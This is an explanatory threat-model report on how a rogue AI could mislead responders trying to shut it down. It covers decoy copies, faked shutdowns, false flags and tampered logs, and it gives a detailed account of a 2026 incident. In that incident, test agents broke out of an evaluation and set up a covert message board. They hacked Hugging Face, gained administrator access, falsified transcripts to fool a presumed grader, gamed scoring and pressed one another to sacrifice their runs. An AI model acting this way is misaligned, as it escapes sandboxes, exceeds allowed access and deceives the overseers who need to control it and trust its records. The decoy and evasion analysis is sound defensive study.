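# How a rogue AI could mislead the people taking it down, and how responders check that it is gone

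## How a takedown proceeds and where deception can enter

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people or organisation responsible for it. A takedown is the coordinated effort to stop every copy of such a system and cut off its accounts, machines and money. The responders are security staff, companies and public authorities. They cannot directly observe that nothing is left, so they infer it from logs, disk contents, bills and network records, and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. An AI system that led them to the wrong conclusion could survive a technically sound takedown. Deception here means an effect on the responders' evidence, regardless of what happens inside the AI system.

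All of this is a threat model, a description of what an adversary could do, assembled from partial evidence. Nobody has documented an AI system using the full set of decoys, feigned shutdowns, planted evidence and spoiled logs. Human intruders have done most of these things, and AI systems have done parts of them, mostly in tests. The rest is conjecture. Clean test results are also less reassuring than they were. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use.

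### Weights, running copies and stored copies

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and puts an input through it. Each process that does this is a running copy, or instance. A stored copy is a weights file that nobody is running.

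A language model only turns input into output, usually text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, feeds the results back, and keeps notes between steps. A model in a harness is called an agent. The harness is small enough to run on an ordinary computer while the model runs elsewhere, such as at a company that charges for each request. So responders who find the harness, with its passwords and keys, have not necessarily found the model's weights. It is also hard to count the agents, because one loaded set of weights can serve many at once.

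Some arithmetic shows why storage and running differ so much for an investigator. Take a model of one trillion parameters at one byte each:

- Stored, it needs 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte, about 1 terabyte. That fits on one disk.
- Running, it needs the same terabyte in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculation. With 80 gigabytes on each chip, 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least thirteen chips, before any working memory for the text in progress.

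At two bytes per parameter, the figures double to 2 terabytes and 25 chips. An operator can use fewer chips by keeping part of the model in slower memory, but the model then runs much more slowly, so thirteen chips is the minimum only for normal operation.

An AI running on thirteen accelerators is hard to miss if someone is looking, because it uses power, runs up a bill and sends network traffic, none of which is true of a copy stored on an unplugged disk. At roughly 700 watts each under full load, the accelerators draw about 9 kilowatts before cooling. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour each, they cost $624 a day, and whoever receives the bill will either pay it or question it. A running agent also exchanges traffic with the systems it is acting on.

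Responders can detect a stored copy mainly from the transfer that created it. Moving a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and a transfer of that size stands out in a traffic log, if the log was kept. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece from late 2026, the co-founder of a security vendor counts 84 days between a breach by an OpenAI agent and OpenAI's notice to Australia, and roughly four months before Google confirmed a breach by its Gemini model. In either case, an organisation that deletes its traffic logs after thirty days would no longer have had the logs it needed to check. Responders can therefore be fairly confident about running copies but still quite unsure about stored ones.

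### The phases of a response, and the question in each

The usual description of this work comes from SP 800-61, the incident-response guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and then a review. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), groups the same work under broader functions. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, while Govern, Identify and Protect cover the preparation. According to the guide, responders in 2012 usually finished within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

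They wrote for incidents in general, not for an intruder that is itself an AI. In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase "requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency) followed with ten voluntary practices for incidents where the AI is the cause, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

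Where the AI is running changes the work a great deal. On a developer's own cluster, one organisation owns the machines, the logs and the off switch. On rented or hacked machines those belong to many parties, some of whom don't know they are involved. (Whether an AI could obtain and keep such machines is a separate matter, which the research group METR has studied as "rogue replication".)

**Detection** starts with something odd, such as an unexplained login or an unexpected bill. Analysts decide whether it amounts to an incident and make a first estimate of its scope, including how many copies of the AI there are. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to look next for signs of the intruder on other potential targets as well as on the machines they already know about. They call estimating an incident's size one of the most challenging parts of the job. A developer searching its own cluster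 can compare what is running with what should be. Stored copies are harder to find even there, because the cluster is supposed to hold the weights, including in backups and training snapshots, and one extra file looks much like the others. Outside the cluster, responders have no inventory to compare against and depend on cloud companies' account records and on machine owners who notice something odd. The AI could mislead responders by leaving decoy copies for them to find. If the decoys seem to explain the alarms, responders could end the search too early or move it to the wrong place.

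During analysis, responders reconstruct the sequence of events, the root cause and the actors involved, and check whether the record is true. Who they blame affects where they search. A team that wrongly blames a human criminal or another company's model will search the wrong accounts. A rogue AI could cause this mistake with a false flag, which is evidence planted to incriminate someone else.

Under the October guidance, the same question determines the type of incident. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of a vendor-sponsored article, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that would undermine controls, policies or human oversight. This excludes an agent that an attacker has hijacked with malicious instructions.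 The vendor's expert objects that investigators seldom know which of the two they are facing during the incident, because they have only an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. The objection seems right, and it implies that if an AI system could pass for a hijacked one, it would change how people classify the incident.

All of these answers depend on the record, which anti-forensics (destroying, hiding, falsifying or discrediting evidence) targets. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect and of their own notes. On a developer's cluster, the AI may be able to write to the same systems that log its behaviour, perhaps with permissions it needs for ordinary work. According to Lebanon24, the agencies want tamper-resistant logs with trusted timestamps, monitoring tools that the agent cannot reach, and a record of the actions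 it attempted and was refused. On someone else's machine, responders have one advantage because the receiving system writes its own log. The vendor co-founder in TechRadar recommends relying on that log and treating an agent's account of itself as a claim. He also complains that the agencies' monitoring layers (model, harness, host and network) omit identity records, such as which access token was used for which action, and these are often the evidence an outside victim holds.

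**Containment** means preventing the incident from expanding, and it comes before removal. A developer can stop jobs, revoke credentials, cut network links and, if necessary, switch off racks. These steps interrupt work, so Saul (2026) tells organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what harm could result from doing nothing.

Beyond the cluster, responders have to ask others to act. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher proposes that, in the worst cases, responders target the data centres, networks, power, robots and factories an AI needs to operate. He concedes that restricting data centres and networks works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and a system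 spread over consumer devices might not depend on it.

At this stage, a rogue AI could fake its own shutdown. From outside, a process that has paused or moved looks the same as one that has ended. Inactivity on the monitored machines doesn't show whether the AI is running elsewhere.

**Eradication.** After containment, responders remove anything that would let the intruder continue or return. Nelson and colleagues recommend identifying all affected machines first, then deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and fixing every vulnerability the intruder exploited. A developer dealing with its own cluster usually wants to keep the model, so it only needs to eliminate unauthorised processes, altered programs and stolen keys. Eradication is easy to do incompletely. At OpenAI in July 2026, responders took a compromised internal service offline on the 5th and evaluations resumed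 on the 7th, but by the 8th agents had found a new way to use the service.

On outside machines, responders also try to delete the weights, and they will often have to take somebody's word that a copy no longer exists. The AI, or a person who holds its weights, could falsely claim to have destroyed the copy. Even a true claim doesn't rule out duplicates made earlier. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, responders have no realistic chance of deleting every copy and can only go after the running instances and their accounts, keys and money.

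During recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, rebuild what they cannot trust and change passwords. They first check the backups for signs of the intruder, since restoring a contaminated backup would bring it back. Nelson and colleagues say an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the attacker is highly sophisticated and the full scope of its tactics is not known. Their guide then has organisations declare the end of recovery "based on criteria", but its only recommendation at that point is to write a report on the incident, so each organisation has to write its own criteria.

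When responders give the all-clear, they assume that the count was right, that any AI activity that went quiet had stopped, and that the logs were accurate. They make no new observation at the end that could replace these assumptions, so any earlier mistake carries over. The most obvious way for the all-clear to be wrong is that a stored copy has survived. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that leaves its weights scattered over consumer devices before containment and starts up again once the emergency measures relax. He offers this as a hypothetical and, as he says, running a large model that way would be very slow.

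### Stopping too early and searching forever

Responders can end the work while a copy survives, or they can go on looking when nothing is left.

Nelson and colleagues write that if responders to an ordinary intrusion stop after a superficial search, the incident may "continue indefinitely on other targets" without the organisation's knowledge. Stopping early could do more harm with a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before the threat is gone brings back the conditions that existed before containment. The situation could even be worse than before, because, as he notes, the restarted system might have learned from its failed attempt, and the responders would have revealed their methods and ended their extra monitoring.

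The burden of an indefinite search depends on what stays switched off. A developer that keeps 10,000 accelerators idle, at the same illustrative $2 an hour each, forgoes $480,000 a day, and its investigators are unavailable for the next incident. Emergency measures that reach into public infrastructure also harm people outside the company. Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down power and production, the top measure on his ladder, would disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people. He says that leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely is one sure way to neutralise a rogue AI, and that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence. He doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

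Decision-makers don't feel the two errors equally. The cost of each extra day of searching is easy to measure, whereas a premature all-clear looks like success until the AI acts again. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay hidden, and he thinks the temptation to restore services would then be strong. Nelson and colleagues treat it as normal that a more thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to operations, and they say responders have to balance the two case by case. In one example, a team lets an attacker continue inside a monitored environment to gather evidence. They warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems.

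A rogue AI could use decoys, silence or claims of destruction to get responders to end the search early, or leave false traces of surviving copies to prolong it. With the cluster described above sitting idle, each false trace that took a day to rule out would cost the developer another $480,000.

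## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident: a real case of incomplete eradication

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff cleaned up after the agents twice. Less than two days after the first clean-up, agents were on the internet again. After the second, staff reported that every workload had been shut down, but six days later they found one more version of the model that needed shutting down. This is the best-documented hunt for misbehaving AI agents so far, because both companies published timelines and outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts.

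The agents should also have been relatively easy to find, because they ran on OpenAI's own cluster and OpenAI describes no attempt by them to copy their weights elsewhere.

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the benchmark with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in any of OpenAI's attempts.

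The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store they all shared. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began probing Artifactory for another way to get a passing score. From May, they also used it to leave messages for one another.

### The first clean-up, and why it failed

On 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using these messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish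 within 30 minutes that an alert from its new monitors is false.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While investigating the outage on the 5th, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt Artifactory without the password all the agents had shared, and with the known vulnerability blocked. OpenAI says the new instance started empty, so the old messages were gone.

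That roughly follows the standard guidance, and the early signs were good. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Part of the explanation is that the responders had closed one route but the agents still had a reason to look for another. The tasks were still impossible and Artifactory was still the only shared service within reach, so agents kept probing it until they found a different, previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the set that no model had ever solved.

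The other part concerns the research model itself, which had been in training while the old message board and the old route to the internet were open. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which software developer Simon Willison built from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts the start of that training at 11 June. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and it thinks this probably made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to them. If so, deleting the messages could not have been enough, because the habit of looking for messages was in the model's weights and every new run started with it.

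There was also a failure to pass information on. One team noticed the message board in May, and the responders to the June alert also identified it, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it during the July clean-up, or did not grasp its significance.

### How two companies learned they were investigating the same intruder

Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on 10 July and got into the company's production systems on 11 July. Less than thirteen hours after first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several clusters. They downloaded private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). For that timeline, the company recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and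 13 July from logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used. The last action came after the security team had cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the same document.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company thought the system was built on a harness meant for security research. It did not know which model the system used, but considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model without any. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

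Hugging Face was right that its attacker was an AI and nearly right about the harness. Neither of its guesses about the model fitted the research model that carried out most of the attack, an unreleased system running in a developer's own test. Hugging Face also said its analysis had helped separate real damage from "decoy activity", but it did not describe the decoys, and OpenAI's later account mentions none. The culprit was still publicly unidentified on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

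Hugging Face also announced on 16 July that it had eradicated the attacker's foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. Nothing published since contradicts this claim about its own clusters. But agents were still active at OpenAI, where they regained administrator access on 19 July. The victim of an attack like this can clean up its own systems thoroughly without knowing whether the attacker is still running elsewhere.

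OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison dates this enquiry to the 16th. On the 19th, an unrelated alert led OpenAI's staff to an outside account on another company's storage service, where agents had been keeping tools and stolen data. The staff preserved the files before removing them, and on the 20th they found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and it replied that it had already replaced two during its own response because the intruder had taken them.

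Two more matches followed. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably one, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. The attribution came a week after the attack ended, from a simple comparison of two sets of records. It worked because both companies had kept the relevant records and the agents had left OpenAI's own address in the victim's logs. If responders had deleted the storage account's contents straight away, they would have lost the credentials that prompted the call.

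### The second clean-up

The alert of 19 July concerned agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different unreleased model. They had found a stolen signing key in a part of Artifactory's storage that was readable without a password. Earlier agents had left it there, apparently after stealing it on 13 July. Artifactory uses this key to approve access, so anyone who holds it can give themselves administrator rights. OpenAI points out that agents able to create new administrator credentials don't need to keep a program hidden on the system.

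The intruder that came back on 19 July was in a sense new. It had different weights and came from a different run, and it picked up where the earlier agents had stopped because of a file they left behind. Ending every process from the first group would not have prevented this.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. These credentials gave them the means to try to interfere with the monitoring, but OpenAI does not report that they used them to do so.

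In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of programs running together on the cluster) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Most or all of these pods, accounts and repositories had presumably appeared since the rebuild two weeks earlier. This time the responders also removed the conditions that had let the agents back in, by blocking ExploitGym from running and taking Artifactory out of the research environment. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster.

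By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Its report does not explain what was left to stop. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint, or training snapshot, from the same family.

OpenAI describes this last checkpoint only as "low-traffic", and does not say how it was found or that it did anything wrong. The delay probably happened because a search that starts with busy workloads reaches quiet ones late, if they are on the list at all. Still, running copies are supposed to be the ones that responders can find, and a company-wide response missed this one on the company's own machines for at least six days, even though, as far as anyone knows, it was not hiding.

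Afterwards, OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did not announce that it had destroyed the checkpoints. Because of the lockdown, the outside researchers who arrived at the end of July could not question the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

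### What the outside investigators found

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The questions they agreed with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine OpenAI's clean-up.

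The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board, made on 20 July, and from about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript records what one agent did during its run and includes its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI first supplied some 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators considered this too narrow, and for their third visit they got 1,196 that mentioned the board. To test whether the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they could see a little over 90% of that activity.

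About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched had used the board. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators estimated that 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents did all this to fool a grader. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They held off submitting them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to defeat this check. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

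Hugging Face, which had no access to the agents' reasoning, inferred that they had come to steal test solutions. The transcripts suggest that the scorer was the stronger motive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. For around 60, the scorer was the main motive. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, but the overall pattern fits the messages on the board.

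### Falsified transcripts

Agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to alter them. At least a fifth of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in doing so, and a group of them developed a working method and shared it on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that falsely recorded an action or its result.

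All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators searched for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but they note that a good falsification would be designed to be hard to find, so the count of 96 is a minimum. Several agents also tried to rewrite the record of something they had already done, but the investigators found no case in which one succeeded. Some agents correctly reasoned that the logs they could edit were not the authoritative ones.

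OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators, however, found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI exported for the investigation, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators confirm this or rule it out. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The discrepancy matters to responders because a transcript is usually the first thing they consult to find out what an agent did.

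The message board seems to have been more reliable. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete entries, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board. The names on the entries could still be wrong, because agents chose their own and could post under each other's. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages.

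### Agents that risked their own runs

Several of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that performed them. For example, an agent might have to disable the program it was supposed to break into, after which it would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents set up scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and were no longer running to read the results. These agents gained nothing from the scripts, and a malfunction could have spoiled their own scores.

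Some agents volunteered, and others gave in to persuasion. The agent that acted as the main coordinator for much of the period appointed long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents that had little computing budget left, or that had already seen a calculated flag and so believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that it had no score left to lose and that its experiment would save hundreds of others. Another agent still had a very large budget when the group asked it to finish early. It wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

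Not all the agents went along. The one that had first proposed the reporting scripts prepared one, but decided that the script put its own task at too much risk and deleted it minutes before submitting.

Agents also arranged for their work to continue after their own runs ended. The agent that had founded the board was running low on budget when it met a newcomer with the same task and far more budget. It gave the newcomer a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. After 13 July, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first wave's practice of signing messages. For responders, this means that the end of an agent's run is weak evidence that its project has ended.

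These agents gave up their own test scores and the rest of their runs for the sake of other agents' scores. The incident shows that such sacrifices can arise without anyone designing them, even among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. But nobody tested here whether a group of agents would sacrifice members to protect the others from responders.

### How much the investigation can bear

All of the investigators' evidence came from OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. The investigators acknowledge that they knew while drafting that a report like theirs could discourage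 other developers from allowing outside investigations, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

A more unusual weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read in six days. So the investigators had agents running on Sol search the data and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they did not catch some of Sol's errors for some time. Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

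Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have, and they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them. They worry in particular that reading about agents colluding could have made Sol more inclined to collude. The most reliable findings are therefore those that do not depend on Sol's judgement, such as the size of the message board and the examples that the investigators read themselves. Findings are least reliable where Sol searched for something and reported little or nothing.

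Hugging Face avoided this problem by accident. It first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had played no part in the attack, and ran it on its own machines.

### Were the agents trying to survive?

Nobody has shown that the agents were trying to mislead human investigators. In every case of transcript tampering that the investigators saw, the agent reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but usually only about the check that blocked their next step. Reasoning about human investigators was rare and weak. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code changes. OpenAI also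 reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

The agents' reaction to losing access supports the same conclusion. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an unidentified outside process killed them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, one agent assumed the errors came from an overloaded service and decided to wait. Another told the board that a credential no longer worked. In the examples the investigators quote, no agent treats the lockout as a sign that responders had begun hunting for them. Some agents also volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, which does not fit well with a theory of self-preservation, at least of the individual run.

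Some evidence points the other way. Agents created persistent accounts and built a channel for sending commands to Hugging Face's machines over time. A human intruder would do this to secure a way back in. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted the access for their tasks, but it would work equally well as a way back in. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July also records that someone deleted pods and storage volumes that agents had created and performed a "cleanup" at 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. It is unclear from the entry whether agents or staff did this.

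Reading the transcripts from that day would probably answer the question, but they fall outside the period the independent investigators examined. OpenAI is therefore the only source of evidence about what the agents were trying to do on 19 and 20 July, when its staff were shutting agents down.

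## Decoy copies: letting some instances be caught

A decoy copy is one that a rogue AI leaves for responders to find, so that they overlook another. The overlooked copy, called the principal copy, either continues the AI's activity or sits in storage until something restarts it. Nobody has documented an AI system doing this. *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, a cybersecurity practitioner's catalogue of possible rogue-AI techniques, has a related entry for dormant backup copies that start when the main ones go down. The entry labels the technique "proposed" and lists the evidence as "None yet". The reasons for taking decoys seriously come from malware, missile defence and probability theory.

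A team that traces an unexplained cloud bill to a decoy and shuts the decoy down may stop searching, because it has explained the bill. If it continues, it will probably check the same cloud provider's other customers next, while the main copy may be running on a hacked university cluster.

Large numbers of decoys could exhaust the responders. This problem has been studied most in missile defence. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) assessed a planned US system that would have destroyed nuclear warheads by colliding with them in space. In one example, an attacker launches two warheads and 500 decoys against 250 interceptors. If the defence cannot tell the objects apart, it has a 250 ÷ 502 chance of hitting each warhead, or just under 50%, and a just under 25% chance of hitting both. The attacker therefore has at least a 75% chance of getting a warhead through.

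Responders have an easier job, because they can come back the next day and a decoy they have removed stays removed. But clearing decoys still takes time. If ten teams each clear one copy a day, 500 decoys take fifty days. A developer that kept the 10,000-accelerator cluster from the earlier example idle for that long would forgo $24 million.

### What makes a decoy worth leaving

A useful decoy has to use fewer resources than the copies it protects, look genuine under responders' tests, and reveal nothing about the other copies. Meeting all three requirements at once is hard.

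In space, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead because there is no air to slow it down. Sessler and colleagues thought that a convincing replica might weigh only a few kilograms. When the objects re-enter the atmosphere, the air slows the light ones first and exposes them. A heavier decoy can pass for a warhead for longer, but the missile can carry fewer of them. StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), reporting the Pentagon's reply to its critics, said that a decoy that imitates every feature of a warhead must have a real warhead's size and weight. Sessler and colleagues answered that the atmosphere might expose the decoys too late for an interceptor that works only above it.

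An AI decoy that passes every test would likewise have to be a full copy. A full copy of the trillion-parameter model described earlier needs at least thirteen accelerators, at $624 a day. Five hundred such decoys would need 6,500 accelerators and cost $312,000 a day, so an AI that wanted to exhaust responders would need something cheaper. A small model in the same harness could produce similar network traffic and log entries, but it would fail when responders gave it a difficult task. An exact stored copy needs only a disk, but its presence would not explain the activity that set off the alarms.

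The attacker can also disguise the warhead, rather than build decoys that resemble it. Sessler and colleagues call this anti-simulation. The attacker hides the warhead in a balloon and releases it among empty balloons. The balloons can all differ in shape and temperature, so that the defence cannot look for the odd one out. A defence that saves time by discarding everything that doesn't match the expected profile is especially vulnerable, because it may discard the warhead.

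Responders to a rogue AI would also have to sort workloads quickly. If they examined only those big enough to run the full model at normal speed, they would miss a main copy running slowly on less hardware, or a harness that sends its requests to a model hosted by an unsuspecting company. It would be sensible to check a random sample of the workloads they ruled out.

Making a decoy that reveals nothing is harder with software than with balloons. A working agent has keys, notes, payment accounts and addresses it sends messages to, and some of these may lead to other copies. If the AI removes them, the decoy no longer looks capable of what the responders are investigating. If it replaces them with false ones, the keys won't open anything and messages to the addresses will get no reply. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a decoy would survive a careful examination, although it could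 still fool responders who are in a hurry.

### How much to believe an easy capture

Catching a copy easily can give responders reason to be less confident that they are finished. How much less depends on what they believed beforehand and how easily they would expect to find a copy.

Suppose responders are 80% sure that there is only one copy. If so, they have a 0.3 probability of finding it easily, since it has reason to hide. In the other 20% of cases there is a principal copy elsewhere and the AI meant responders to find this one, which makes an easy find much more likely, at 0.9. They then find a copy easily. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares the two ways this could have happened:

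- There was one copy, and they found it easily: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- There was a decoy, and they found it easily: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The chance that the responders have caught the only copy is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%, down from 80%.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities for a rogue AI. The result changes as follows if one assumption changes at a time:

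| Assumption | Chance that the captured copy was the only one |
|---|---|
| As above | 57% |
| Responders were 95% sure at the start | 86% |
| Responders were 50% sure at the start | 25% |
| A lone copy has a 0.6 chance of being easy to find | 73% |
| A lone copy and a decoy are equally easy to find | 80% |

An easy capture should reduce responders' confidence that they have found the only copy, even if deception is unlikely, because it is easier to find one copy when there are more of them. Suppose half of the 20% covers cases where two ordinary copies are both trying to hide, and each has a 0.3 chance of being easy to find. The chance of easily finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, compared with 0.3 for a lone copy. Responders who find one easily should then be 63% sure that it was the only one.

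A difficult capture is more reassuring. If responders find their first copy only after a long search, the same method gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for a lone copy and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for a decoy, so they can be 97% sure that it was the only copy. An AI could anticipate this reasoning and hide its decoy better. But a decoy hidden as well as a lone copy would be easy to find only 30% of the time, and the rest of the time responders might find the principal copy first.

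### Signalling games

Game theorists study this sort of mutual anticipation with signalling games. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, called the sender's type, and chooses a message that may be false. The receiver revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then acts. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy and the receiver's beliefs are consistent with the sender's strategy. Here, the rogue AI is the sender, its type is whether other copies exist, and the captured copy is its message that there are none.

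Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, review 24 articles that use game theory to study deception by defenders, such as honeypots, which are fake systems that attract intruders. They exclude malicious deception, so applying the results to a rogue AI means swapping the roles. They distinguish honeypots, which are meant to attract attention, from decoys, which mostly serve to hide something real.

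One model in the survey, by Carroll and Grosu, lets a defender disguise honeypots as real systems and real systems as honeypots. The defender never gains by revealing which is which, so the game has no equilibrium in which the intruder can tell them apart with certainty from the messages alone. Çeker and colleagues later changed the model so that each disguise reduces the defender's payoff. For some sizes of that reduction, the defender does better without disguises, and the messages become reliable. For responders, this is an argument for choosing tests that take a lot of resources to pass rather than tests that are merely clever.

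In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018), the receiver also has a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the sender lies. The detector has a true-positive rate β, the chance of an alarm when the message is false, and a false-positive rate α, the chance of an alarm when it is true. If the AI sends the message "there are no others" whether or not it is true, the message carries no information and only the detector matters. Writing p for the earlier belief that there is one copy, the belief after a test without an alarm is:

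(1 − α) × p ÷ [(1 − α) × p + (1 − β) × (1 − p)]

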